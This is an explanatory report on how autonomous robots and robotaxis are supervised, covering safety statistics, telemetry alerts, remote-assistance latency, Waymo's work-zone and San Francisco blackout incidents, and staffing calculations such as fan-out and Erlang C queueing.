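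Tesla seems to have removed its in-car monitors in Austin by August. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, is suitably cautious because the evidence did not come from Tesla. It came from two weeks of observations by RobotaxiTracker, a website that tracks the fleet, according to IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026). In September, The Texas Tribune (2026) cited the same site for a count of more than 200 cars without safety drivers across Austin and five other cities in Texas and Florida. A tracker can more easily confirm that the front seats are empty than distinguish an escort car from other Teslas in traffic. It also can't detect Tesla's remote operators.

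Tesla has since moved on to the Cybercab, a two-seater. It has no steering wheel or pedals for an employee inside to use, so a chase car may be the more practical way to supervise it in person. Tesla planned to start unsupervised Cybercab rides in Dallas in November 2026, according to Infobae's *En video* (2026).

### When the team can go home

A company can withdraw a chase team once something else does each of the team's jobs or the job no longer needs doing. A robotaxi that can stop itself safely and drive to a depot to charge already does two of those jobs. Inspections between trips may find the rattles and loose panels that a follower would have noticed. Humanoids are further from this point because they can fall on someone and can't always get back up.

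It is useful to record, for every physical intervention, how long the robot could have waited for help. A delivery robot stuck against a kerb and out of everyone's way can wait 20 minutes for staff to drive over, so a company can handle such cases with a van that serves the whole district instead of a chase team. If an engineer grabbed the robot a moment before it rolled into a pushchair, only someone already there could have helped. Before withdrawing the chase team, the company has to show that interventions this urgent have become rare enough to accept.

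The team's presence makes that harder to show. When an engineer steps in early, the team can't see whether the robot would have recovered. Counting every such case as a failure makes the robot look worse than it is, while excluding them all makes it look better. Replaying the recorded sensor data in simulation can settle some of them. A chase car also changes the traffic, because other vehicles can't rear-end a robotaxi with an escort directly behind it. Some of the kilometres driven with the escort therefore don't represent conditions after it is withdrawn. This is a good reason to withdraw the team in stages, first to a longer following distance, then to a parked position nearby.

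### What a clean record proves

Suppose a robot has covered *n* kilometres with no critical event, such as an injury or a collision that the team had to prevent. The rate of critical events could still be above zero, but statisticians can estimate its likely upper limit with a shortcut called the rule of three.

Let λ be the average number of critical events per kilometre, and assume that events are independent and that λ stays the same throughout. The chance of covering *n* kilometres without a single event is then

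P(no event) = e^(−λ*n*)

A higher rate makes a clean record less likely. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) / *n* = 2.996 / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

For 10,000 kilometres without an injury, the upper bound on the injury rate is 3 in 10,000, or about one per 3,300 kilometres. The true rate may be far lower, but a robot that hurt someone every 3,300 kilometres on average would still have a one-in-twenty chance of producing the same record, so the record can't show that the robot is safer than that. The same formula, applied to attempts instead of kilometres, gave an upper bound of one failure per hundred attempts for the delivery robot's 300 branches.

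The rule gives the following bounds for some of the distances reported in the news. Each bound applies only to a kind of event that never happened over that distance.

| Distance | Kilometres | Upper bound if there was no event |
|---|---|---|
| The 18 autonomous finishers in Beijing | 380 | One per 127 km |
| A short trial with a chase team | 10,000 | One per 3,300 km |
| Tesla's robotaxis (3.3 million miles) | 5.3 million | One per 1.8 million km |
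| Waymo's robotaxis (271 million miles) | 436 million | One per 145 million km |

The Beijing row makes the robots look more reliable than they were, because it leaves out every robot that broke down. Even so, 127 kilometres is only six half-marathons. The robotaxi distances are the companies' totals, as reported by Infobae. Tesla's comes from its new safety report, and Waymo's covers the period up to June 2026.

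The distance required grows in proportion to how rare the harm must be. If an operator accepts one harmless fall every 100 kilometres, 300 kilometres without a fall are enough. If the limit is one serious injury every ten million kilometres, the operator needs 30 million kilometres without such an injury. A hundred delivery robots that each cover 20 kilometres a day would take 41 years to travel that far.

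It is harder still to show that robotaxis cause fewer deaths. American traffic kills roughly one person for every 80 to 90 million miles driven. To show at 95 per cent confidence that a robotaxi does better, a company would need about 240 to 270 million miles without a death. Waymo's total has just passed that distance, but the total doesn't show whether anyone died, and the company's analysts would also have to decide whether to count a death in a crash that another driver caused. Tesla's total is less than 2 per cent of the distance needed. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reports that Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week in October 2026, while Waymo drove seven times as many nationally. A week of driving in one city adds very little evidence about death rates.

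If one event occurs instead of none, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so the operator needs almost 60 per cent more distance to support the same bound. Operators can learn faster from hard braking, near misses and staged tests, which produce many more data points per kilometre. This evidence is useful only to the extent that near misses predict injuries, and a company has to demonstrate that link for its own robot.

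The formula also assumes that λ stays the same, but any software update could change it. Restarting the count at zero kilometres is about right for a new driving model but too strict for a corrected street name on a map. For updates in between, an engineer might count the old kilometres at a discount. If the 10,000 clean kilometres count for half after an update and the new version has added 1,000 of its own, the total is 6,000 and the bound rises from one event per 3,300 kilometres to one per 2,000. The discount is a judgement, and a company eager to cut staff will tend to choose a small one. Bringing the chase team back for a while after a major update is a simpler way to handle the doubt than arguing about the number.

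A software update can also change which events are counted. Hurd describes such a change to Full Self-Driving, the driver-assistance software in Tesla's customer cars. Earlier versions handed control to the driver immediately when they met certain errors, while the newer one keeps trying to recover by itself. In January 2026, a group used the newer version to drive about 4,500 kilometres from Los Angeles to New York with no human intervention. Zero events over that distance give a bound of one per 1,500 kilometres. But the recovery feature triggered twice during the trip, and the older software would have handed control to the driver both times. Counting those two recoveries as events changes the bound to about one per 700 kilometres.

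## How does telemetry show that a robot needs help?

Once a chase team no longer follows a robot, the people responsible for it depend on its telemetry and on reports from passengers or passers-by. A robot sends far more data than anyone can read, so software has to pick out the few readings that indicate a problem. This works well for a flat battery but much less well when the robot has misread the road, because all the readings may then look normal.

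### From readings to alerts

The most basic signal is a heartbeat, a short message that the robot sends at a fixed interval, say once a second, to show that it is switched on and connected. The robot usually sends its battery charge, motor temperatures and fault codes with the heartbeat. It also reports its estimated position, how uncertain that estimate is, and the path it plans to take. Video needs perhaps a thousand times as much data as everything else combined, so a company may stream it only when somebody opens the camera view.

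The simplest alerts go off when a reading crosses a threshold. A delivery robot might alert the person monitoring it when its battery falls below 20 per cent or a wheel motor passes 80 degrees. The right limit for position uncertainty depends on the place, because an error of 30 centimetres is harmless in the middle of a square but could put a wheel over the kerb on a narrow pavement. Engineers usually require a reading to stay past its limit for some seconds before the alert goes off, since a reading that hovers around the limit would otherwise trigger it repeatedly.

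A watchdog timer counts down, restarts whenever an expected signal arrives, and raises an alert if it reaches zero. A timer in the control centre detects when a robot has stopped sending heartbeats, while one on the robot can detect a lost link or a frozen program and stop the motors. A heartbeat sent by the radio unit may continue after the program that reads the cameras has crashed, so each important program needs its own timer. A timer can also track progress. The delivery robot moving back and forth in front of the branch has a full battery and cool motors, but a progress timer can detect that it has come no closer to its address in four minutes.

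An anomaly detector learns which combinations of readings are normal. For example, a knee motor temperature of 60 degrees is normal while a humanoid climbs stairs but suspicious while it stands still, and a single temperature limit can't distinguish these cases. The detector may catch faults that nobody thought to set a limit for, but it may also raise alerts about harmless new conditions, such as the first snowfall.

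Even a detector that is rarely wrong can raise more false alerts than real ones. Suppose it checks each of 100 robots once a minute for ten hours and raises a false alert in one check out of a thousand. That makes 60,000 checks and about 60 false alerts a day. If the robots get into real trouble ten times a day and the detector catches every case, only one alert in seven is real. Looser limits would reduce false alerts, but the company would then catch some real problems later or not at all.

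### A person notices, or the robot asks

Companies differ in whether they expect a person or the software to notice a problem. Waymo relies on the software. It wrote in its letter to Senator Markey that its agents respond only to requests and do not watch cars to identify when they should step in. Tesla's remote staff watch a queue of requests and cannot connect to a car at will, though passengers can also ask for help. Zoox both monitors its fleet and answers requests.

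A person watching a robot's telemetry can catch an error that the software has missed, as long as the error appears in the data and the person is paying attention. Watching takes the same attention whether or not anything happens. If the software instead sends requests for help, the person spends time only when a request arrives, and the request states the question, so the person doesn't have to work out what is wrong. But the software can send requests only about problems it has detected.

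Some problems, such as collisions, are easy to detect because they leave a clear trace in the car's sensors. Waymo has designed its collision alerts to reach operators in about 100 milliseconds, and the car pulls over whether or not a person confirms the crash. Misunderstanding a road sign leaves no such trace, so it is harder to detect.

### One request from start to finish

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car approaching roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. They could mean that the lane shifts or closes. The software sends a question about which lane the cones are meant to close.

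An assignment system sends the question to an available agent certified for that type of request. Because the agents work as a pool, the one who answers has probably not seen this car before and has to understand the scene from scratch. Live video from the outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected help with this. The agent can also rewind the video to see how the scene developed.

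The car keeps driving or waiting while the agent looks. Waymo wrote to the senator that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before the agent answers. If the software still can't interpret the cones, the agent might mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or, in the hardest cases, draw a path. The exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the agent's time to look and reply.

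The software then checks the answer against current sensor data. In one of Waymo's videos, an agent suggests a path, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to cross that path. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make space and rejoins the road along a path the agent proposed. It could also have rejected the path. The agent returns to the pool, and the company logs the exchange. If the advice doesn't get the car moving, it stays stopped until roadside staff come and drive it away.

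The onboard check protects well against an answer that would send the car into something its sensors detect, but much less well against a wrong answer about the situation that prompted the request. If the software can't interpret the cones, it has little basis for rejecting an agent's misreading of them. The same weakness may explain why a Waymo car in Austin passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information.

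Waymo's software resolves most of its requests for help without human advice, so the number of requests greatly overstates how often a car acts on that advice. Waymo cites this as a reason not to publish the number. It could publish both the number of requests sent and the number of answers used, and the gap between them would also show how cautiously the company has set the software to request help.

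### How far the car travels while the message does

Senator Edward J. Markey's staff collected latency figures from five of the seven companies they questioned. The table lists those figures from his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* and adds the distance a car travels in that time at 45 miles an hour, or about 20 metres a second.

| Link | One-way latency | Distance at 45 mph |
|---|---|---|
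| Waymo, American centres | 150 ms | 3 m |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | 5 m |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 2–3 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 10 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 4 m |
| Motional, car to agent | 300 ms | 6 m |
| Motional, agent to car | 80 ms | 1.6 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 7 m |

These numbers aren't fully comparable. Waymo's are medians, so half its messages take longer, and the company gave no worst case. Motional's slow direction probably carries the pictures, which need much more data than a reply.

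In remote driving, delay matters in both directions. If the link takes 150 milliseconds each way, a car at 45 miles an hour travels 6 metres between sending an image and receiving a brake command, even if the operator reacts instantly. Delay also makes steering harder, because steering requires continuous small corrections. The operator responds to a drift that has already changed, turns the wheel too far, and sees the result too late, so the car can start to weave. The senator's office cites 2019 research by Neumeier and colleagues suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Speed matters as much as delay, since a car at 10 miles an hour covers only 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

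That is the highest speed at which Tesla lets its staff drive a robotaxi directly. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and the system checks the quality of the connection before it accepts commands. These limits are sensible, but Tesla gave the senator no latency figures. Its figures would have been the most useful, because it is the only one of the seven companies whose staff may drive the cars.

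Delay matters less for advice because the situation it concerns usually changes slowly. The cones will still be in the same place a quarter of a second later, and if a cyclist has appeared, the car's own sensors should detect the cyclist. The person's response time is also much longer than the latency. If an answer takes five seconds, a car at 45 miles an hour covers 100 metres before it arrives, and a delay of 150 milliseconds in each direction accounts for only six of those metres. For most questions the car therefore has to slow down or stop anyway, and Motional wrote that its exchanges typically happen at a standstill or at very low speed.

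Senator Markey's office still objects to Waymo's centres in the Philippines, partly because distance adds delay. Waymo replied that the network route matters more than the distance, and that its two American sites have the same latency despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. The office is right that distance matters over an ocean. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal takes at least 55 milliseconds to cover the roughly 11,000 kilometres from California to Manila. That is more than half of the extra 100 milliseconds Waymo reports. But an extra tenth of a second is a weak argument against using those centres for advice about traffic cones.

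### When the link fails

A robot can lose its link when it enters a tunnel, when many nearby phones are using the network or when the control centre has a power cut. If one of Waymo's centres goes down, another takes over its work. If a car loses contact altogether, it can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. Zoox's robotaxis can also pull over without a connection. Interiano wrote that Aurora's trucks would do something similar, such as leaving the freeway, if a specialist failed to answer for any reason. Motional and Nuro likewise program their cars to reach a safe state.

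The senator's office reads this as an admission that the cars rely on timely human help, since they stop working until the connection returns. It does show that the companies are unwilling to run a service without the link, which is some evidence of how much they value it. The cars also need the link to stay safe unless they can always find a safe place to stop by themselves, which the office rightly calls an assumption. The hardest time to lose contact is during a request for help, because the software must then choose a stopping place on a road it already has trouble interpreting.

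Engineers also have to choose how long a robot should wait before it treats the link as lost. A half-second limit would make a car pull over at every brief loss of mobile coverage, but a one-minute limit could let a remotely driven robot travel a long way with nobody in control. Remotely driven robots therefore need a much shorter limit than robots that drive themselves. Old messages can also be dangerous. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands so that approval to enter a gap in traffic can't take effect after the gap has closed.

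Stopping is also a poor fallback for some robots. A drone that loses its link typically flies back to its starting point or lands, and a humanoid on a staircase would have to lower itself without falling before it could safely switch off.

### Errors that the robot can't detect

All these arrangements work best when the software detects that something is wrong. A flood problem in Waymo's cars is an example of a failure that is easier to catch. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, a car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping. Since the car had detected the hazard, a simple rule could have raised an alert whenever a car reported deep water ahead and kept moving.

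Freeway roadworks are a harder case for telemetry. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported that six of its cars had driven past ramp closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix in April, and seven more had passed between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco on a single day in May. The company said that in the May cases the software had prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the work zone, or both. If the software failed to recognise the work zone, nothing would have triggered a request for help, and a monitor who looked only at status data would have seen a healthy car at normal speed on its planned route.

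Passengers could tell that something was wrong. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes Elliot Slade, who was riding through a work zone with his fiancée in May. He saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and the car "sped up". Even if the software had requested help at the first cone, the request would have come very late. At 65 miles an hour a car covers 29 metres a second, so it would have travelled about 145 metres if an answer took five seconds.

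Waymo updated the software in June to recognise work zones better and to slow down when the car detects that it may be in one. It also made more remote assistance available for cars that enter a zone, and changed its operations to identify planned roadworks in advance. The last measure is the most promising for catching errors that the car doesn't detect, because it can use information from outside the car. A company that compares a car's position with the highway authority's list of closures can find the mistake even when the cameras have missed every cone.

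Despite the fixes, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 on 5 November 2026, according to KPBS's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then also restricted freeway driving elsewhere. The Route 101 cases involved no injuries or collisions, as Waymo points out, but this is weak evidence that the risk was low, since workers may have been standing somewhere else.

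A list of planned closures would not have helped with the patrol cars. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes police weaving slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, usually to clear debris or reach an accident. He was confused when he first met this manoeuvre and didn't know the rule, but he could tell that the situation was strange, so he slowed down and stayed behind. To ask for help in time, a robot must also be able to tell when a situation is strange.

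Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place, so several cars choosing the same route isn't evidence that the route is right. When one car makes a mistake, the company's best chance to keep the others from repeating it is to notice that first car and close the road to the rest.

### Making a robot ask when it is unsure

A neural network usually gives each possible answer a score that looks like a probability, so a robot can ask for help when the top score is low. But networks are often overconfident, so answers with a score of 0.9 may be right less than nine times out of ten.

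Conformal prediction corrects for this with a set of test cases whose right answers are known. For each of *n* cases, engineers take the score *p* that the network gave to the right answer and compute an error

*s* = 1 − *p*

They sort the errors from smallest to largest. If they will accept missing the right answer in a share α of cases, they use as their limit *q* the error at position

⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

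where the brackets mean rounding up. In a new situation, the robot keeps every answer whose error is at most *q*. If one answer is left, it acts; if several are left, it asks. (If none is left, it should ask as well.)

In the cones example, with 99 test cases and α = 0.1, the limit is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.8, the robot keeps every answer with a score of at least 0.2. If it gives "left lane closed" 0.55, "right lane closed" 0.30 and "no lane closed" 0.15, two answers remain and it sends a question. If the scores are 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, only one answer remains and the robot drives on.

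The method guarantees that, at least 90 per cent of the time, the answers it keeps include the right one, however inaccurate the network's confidence scores are. But this is an average over all situations, so a robot could meet the guarantee while doing badly at roadworks if it did well enough on ordinary roads. The guarantee also holds only if new situations come from the same mix as the test cases, and a police road block probably doesn't. If the right answer isn't on the list of possible answers to begin with, changing the limit can't add it.

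KnowNo, a 2023 method from researchers at Princeton and Google DeepMind, applies this to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. If a person tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter, the robot should find that two actions remain and ask which bowl the person means. The method suits this case because the ambiguity is in the instruction and the right action is on the list.

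A lower α makes the robot miss fewer right answers and ask more questions. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how this caution caused problems in December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and made so many confirmation requests that a backlog built up, according to a company statement quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software.

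Vision-language-action models need a different kind of check because they produce a stream of movements instead of choosing from a list. A failure detector monitors the policy as it runs. One type has the policy compute its next movements several times and raises an alert if the results are inconsistent. SAFE (Gu et al., 2025) instead uses a small second network, trained on recorded successes and failures, to detect failures from the policy network's internal activity. It could flag failures on tasks missing from its training data, both in simulation and on real robot arms. FAIL-Detect (Xu et al., 2025) needs only recordings of successful runs and detects departures from them, which is useful because failures are slow and sometimes expensive to collect.

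FAIL-Detect also uses conformal prediction to set its alert limit, but engineers calibrate it on successful runs, so the guarantee covers only how often the detector interrupts a run that was going well. The share of failures it catches matters more for safety, and the method doesn't guarantee any particular share.

Checking for disagreement can also miss failures. If a policy reaches for a bottle that is no longer there, as in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, its outputs could agree perfectly while it fails. A threshold on how far the gripper closes would work better here, because a gripper that closes completely isn't holding a bottle.

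### Twenty minutes from the nearest operator

Radio signals take about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are. Operators see what a rover did minutes earlier, so they can't drive it live. Engineers send a plan for the day, and the rover carries it out alone. Perseverance, which landed in 2021, also chooses its own way around rocks. If a rover tilts too far or a motor draws too much current, it stops, reports the problem and waits for instructions.

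Even at a few centimetres a second, a rover can get stuck without its software detecting it. In April 2005, NASA's Opportunity drove into a ripple of soft sand. The software estimated distance from wheel turns, so it registered forward movement while the spinning wheels dug the rover in. Engineers needed more than five weeks to get it out. They then had the rover compare camera images as it drove, so that it would stop if its wheels were turning much faster than it was moving. They could set a cautious limit because a rover that stops unnecessarily loses a day's driving but doesn't block anyone's way.

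## How many robots can one person supervise?

A team of engineers plans the day of a single Mars rover. A delivery company can't staff its robots that way, because a robot that takes up one person's full attention saves no labour. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise at once without the robots' performance falling, and the company wants it to be high. A simple formula gives an upper limit on fan-out from two measured times, but a company that staffed its fleet at that limit would leave many robots waiting, mainly because robots can need help at the same time.

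### Neglect time and interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably alone, and interaction time is how long a person spends on it each time it needs help. Suppose a delivery robot repeatedly runs for 29 minutes, gets stuck and needs one minute of a person's time. Each cycle lasts 30 minutes, which leaves the person 29 minutes for other robots.

With *N* identical robots, each needs one interaction per cycle. The person can serve them all as long as the interactions fit into one cycle:

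*N* × interaction time ≤ neglect time + interaction time

The largest *N* that fits is the fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If a robot's neglect time (how long it can run unattended) is 29 times its interaction time (how long a person must attend to it), the fan-out is (29 + 1) / 1, or 30 robots. If a person steers the robot the whole way, the neglect time is zero and the fan-out is one, however skilled that person is.

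Engineers can increase the number of robots one person can supervise by making each robot run alone for longer or by shortening each interaction. If a robot runs alone for 59 minutes instead of 29, the number doubles from 30 to 60. Cutting the interaction from one minute to half a minute instead raises it to 59, and clearer pictures or a ready-made list of answers may achieve that more cheaply than better driving software.

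The formula optimistically assumes that each robot needs help just as the person finishes with the previous one, and that the person can switch between robots instantly. An extra half-minute to understand each new scene would cut the fan-out in the example from 30 to about 20. The formula also assumes that the person takes no breaks and answers as carefully in the seventh hour as in the first.

The formula also leaves out the time spent watching. If a person has to look through each robot's camera for ten seconds every five minutes to check whether it is stuck, that adds a minute per cycle, as much as the interaction itself, and the fan-out drops to about 15. Neglect time also depends on how a company interprets "acceptably". If the company accepts a robot standing in front of a branch for five minutes, that robot's neglect time is longer.

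### Why 30 robots per person is too many

If each of 100 such robots asks for help once every 30 minutes, and an answer takes one minute on average, the formula gives 3.3 people. A manager might therefore put four on duty and expect them to have some spare time.

But the requests arrive at random, so a minute may pass with none, or seven may come together. Telephone companies had the same problem with callers, and the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang published a solution in 1917. His formula, now known as Erlang C, applies when requests arrive independently, join a single queue and go to the next free person.

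Let λ be the number of requests per minute, μ the number one person can answer per minute, and *c* the number of people on duty. The load is *a* = λ/μ. In the example λ is 100/30, or 3.33, and μ is 1, so *a* is also 3.33. The chance that a request has to wait is

P(wait) = *B* / (*S* + *B*)

where

*B* = (*a*^*c* / *c*!) × *c* / (*c* − *a*)

*S* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^(*c*−1) / (*c*−1)!

and the average wait, counting the requests that get an answer at once, is

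average wait = P(wait) / (*c*μ − λ)

For four people, *B* is 30.9 and *S* is 16.1, so 66 per cent of requests have to wait. Dividing 0.66 by 0.67 gives an average wait of just under a minute.

| People on duty | Robots per person | Share of time busy | Requests that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 83% | 66% | 59 s |
| 5 | 20 | 67% | 33% | 12 s |
| 6 | 17 | 56% | 15% | 3 s |

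With four people, about one request in six waits longer than two minutes. With six, fewer than one in a thousand does, but the six have no requests to handle for 44 per cent of their shift. A manager who looks only at how busy they are will want to cut the team to four. Whether the longer waits would matter depends on where the robots are, since a delivery robot beside a hedge can wait two minutes more easily than a car in the middle of a junction.

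The wait depends on whether supervisors share a queue, and also on the number of robots per person. If the company gave each of the six people a separate group of about 17 robots instead of one shared queue, the average wait would rise from 3 seconds to well over a minute, because one person could have three requests while a colleague had none. A large fleet sharing one queue can therefore run safely with more robots per person than a small fleet can.

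Shift work lowers the ratio further. A desk staffed day and night needs 168 hours of work a week, or about 4.2 people on 40-hour contracts. Six desks need about 25 employees, before allowing for holidays and illness, so a fleet that would have 30 robots per person under the formula has four per employee.

If snow doubles the rate of requests, the robots send 6.67 a minute, but six people can answer only six. By Erlang's formula, the queue grows without limit, at about 40 requests an hour. In a real fleet of 100, it would level off at around ten robots, because a waiting robot doesn't send another request. The six people still couldn't clear the queue, even if they worked without a pause.

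### When the whole fleet asks at once

Snow also breaks the assumption that requests are independent. Robots affected by the same snow, street parade or faulty software update are likely to ask for help at the same time. Correlated requests are much harder to staff for than random ones. If all 100 robots ask within the same few seconds, six people need 17 minutes to answer them, and the average robot waits about eight minutes. Finishing within two minutes would take 50 people, who would have almost nothing to do on other days.

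The San Francisco power failure of 20 December 2025 caused many of Waymo's cars to ask for help at once. They stood still at dark traffic signals while their confirmation requests waited in a backlog. Waymo wrote that it had introduced these checks during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale. The number of requests grows with the number of cars at dark junctions, so a rule that adds only a few requests in a small fleet can overwhelm the staff of a large one.

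Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. Some signals went dark around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to rise far above their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars stayed stopped at junctions. The company suspended its rides at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo doesn't explain in the filing why the surge came about five hours after the first signals failed. Evening traffic and darkness are possible reasons.

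Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent ended when the car drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the rest. Waymo notes that the total includes stops in ordinary congestion as well as those at dark signals.

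Waymo first claimed that these numbers were confidential, and Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) covered its refusal to release them. After the numbers became public, KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transport planning authority, both misreported more than 1,500 stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The stops averaged about two per car.

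### What the city's records add

The best independent check is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's emergency management, fire and police departments. Agency staff found 42 separate reports of incidents with autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one of these blockages held up a vehicle for 41 minutes.

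The records support the company's main point that too few people were answering. The city's 911 dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The dispatchers were calling about cars that were already waiting in a separate queue for remote assistance.

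But the records show a longer and more serious disruption than the company's timeline does. The first firefighters to reach the burning substation, at 2:20 p.m., had to move a Waymo car that was in the way. This was well before the surge, but one car is weak evidence of a backlog because it may have stopped for some other reason. An ambulance set out at 5:14 p.m. and was delayed 40 minutes by a disabled Waymo car. Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo suspended rides. The suspension didn't take the cars off the streets, and those heading back to a depot presumably had to cross more dark junctions.

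The two sides also disagree about how many cars emergency crews had to move. Waymo knows of two, while SFMTA found records of at least four incidents in which crews moved cars. SFMTA admits that its records serve other purposes, probably miss many cases, and can't separate the effects of the cars from those of the power failure. Each side also had a reason to describe the evening in a way that supported its position, since SFMTA was asking the commission for stricter rules and Waymo was arguing that the event required none.

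SFMTA reports that dispatchers called Waymo at 5:43 p.m. about a car that was blocking Grant Avenue near a fire and were still on hold ten minutes later. Mayor Daniel Lurie's text messages, which the San Francisco Chronicle obtained and Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reprinted, support that account. They show that he wrote to the company's co-chief executive at 5:46 about a car on the same street. The normal channel has failed when a mayor has to text a chief executive to get one car moved. It had also failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same hotline and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

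CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* gives a different explanation: the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with the company. Both explanations can be partly true, since a weak network would also delay answers. But Waymo's filing doesn't list lost connections as a cause, even though the company has an incentive to mention them because they would shift some of the blame to someone else. The surge of requests is therefore more likely to be the main cause, but nobody outside the company can say how much the network contributed without the connection logs.

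### More people or fewer questions

A rough calculation shows how easily the backlog could have formed. Suppose 600 of the 829 cars were on the road at once, each requested help every five minutes, and each answer took half a minute. These inputs are guesses, but none is extreme. They give 120 requests a minute, enough to keep 60 people busy with one city. CBS News reports that Waymo has about 70 people on duty at any time for its entire fleet. KQED reports that it employs 70 in total, which would leave far fewer on duty at once.

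Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup staff for events like the San Francisco outage. She argues in a Reuters analysis, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026), that remote staff exist for the times when the system doesn't respond as it should. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the Chronicle that the cars could have cleared the jams if they hadn't needed to ask remote staff. The cars crossed 7,000 dark signals that day, which lends his claim some support, but it can't be settled because Waymo hasn't published how often an agent told a car to stay where it was.

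Waymo's main response was to reduce the number of requests. Its software now alerts staff when requests about dark traffic signals spike, and staff can mark a region as having a power failure so that cars there send fewer requests. One decision then replaces hundreds of identical ones. This remedy for correlated requests takes the least effort, because a common cause often has a common answer, but a wrong answer would reach every car in the region at once. Waymo told the city that it had also improved its staffing for large incidents, but gave no numbers.

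Such a mark works only for a problem someone has foreseen. Philip Koopman, whom Reuters also interviewed, argued that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. After an earthquake, one car might face a cracked bridge, another a fallen wall and a third a crowd in the road. The requests for help would arrive together, as in a power failure, but they would need different answers.

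### What people manage in experiments

The analysis so far assumes little about the supervisor beyond a rate of one answer a minute. Experiments can test how people cope when several robots need their attention at once.

In 2004 Dan Olsen and Stephen Wood had people run a search with simulated robots by giving each robot a goal. The benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight, according to the summary in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014). Olsen and Wood expected the plateau to depend heavily on the task, so a company planning its staffing can't assume that eight will hold for its own tasks and robots.

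Becker and his colleagues got a quite different result from their own online game, in which players steered up to 500 simulated robots. Players pushed a block through a maze fastest with about 130. They could handle so many because every robot received the same command, as all the cars in a region do when Waymo marks a power failure. In another version of the game, players did better when the screen showed only the group's average position and spread than when it showed every robot. The game recorded only completed attempts, so the results leave out players who gave up.

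Most supervised robots need separate decisions, and then someone has to work out which robot to attend to next. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, trained software to make that choice. Twelve participants guided simulated robots through three rooms with hazards in a video game. Each participant first managed four robots, few enough to keep an eye on, while the software recorded which one the person chose to control. From these choices it learned a score φ for how useful it would be to take over a robot in a given state *s*. The model assumes that the person picks robot *i* with probability

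P(*i*) = e^φ(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^φ(*s*ⱼ)

If three robots have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the person picks them 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time, respectively. This lets the software learn from comparisons between robots. A robot that the person ignored may still have needed help, but less urgently than the one the person chose.

The participants then managed 12 robots with and without the software, which switched them at regular intervals to the robot with the highest score. The human-robot team performed significantly better with the software (F(1,184) = 12.96, p < 0.001). Participants also found the task easier with it (4.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.9 without it). In an early trial, the software only highlighted the robot it recommended, but people found that confusing and preferred the automatic switch.

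The study is good evidence that choosing a robot is a separate burden and that software can take over part of it. It doesn't show that one person can supervise 12 robots, because Swamy and colleagues compared two ways of handling 12 and didn't look for the number at which performance starts to fall. The robots also followed a deliberately simple policy that often needed correcting. The team tried the method on real machines, but with only three small robots and one of the researchers at the controls.

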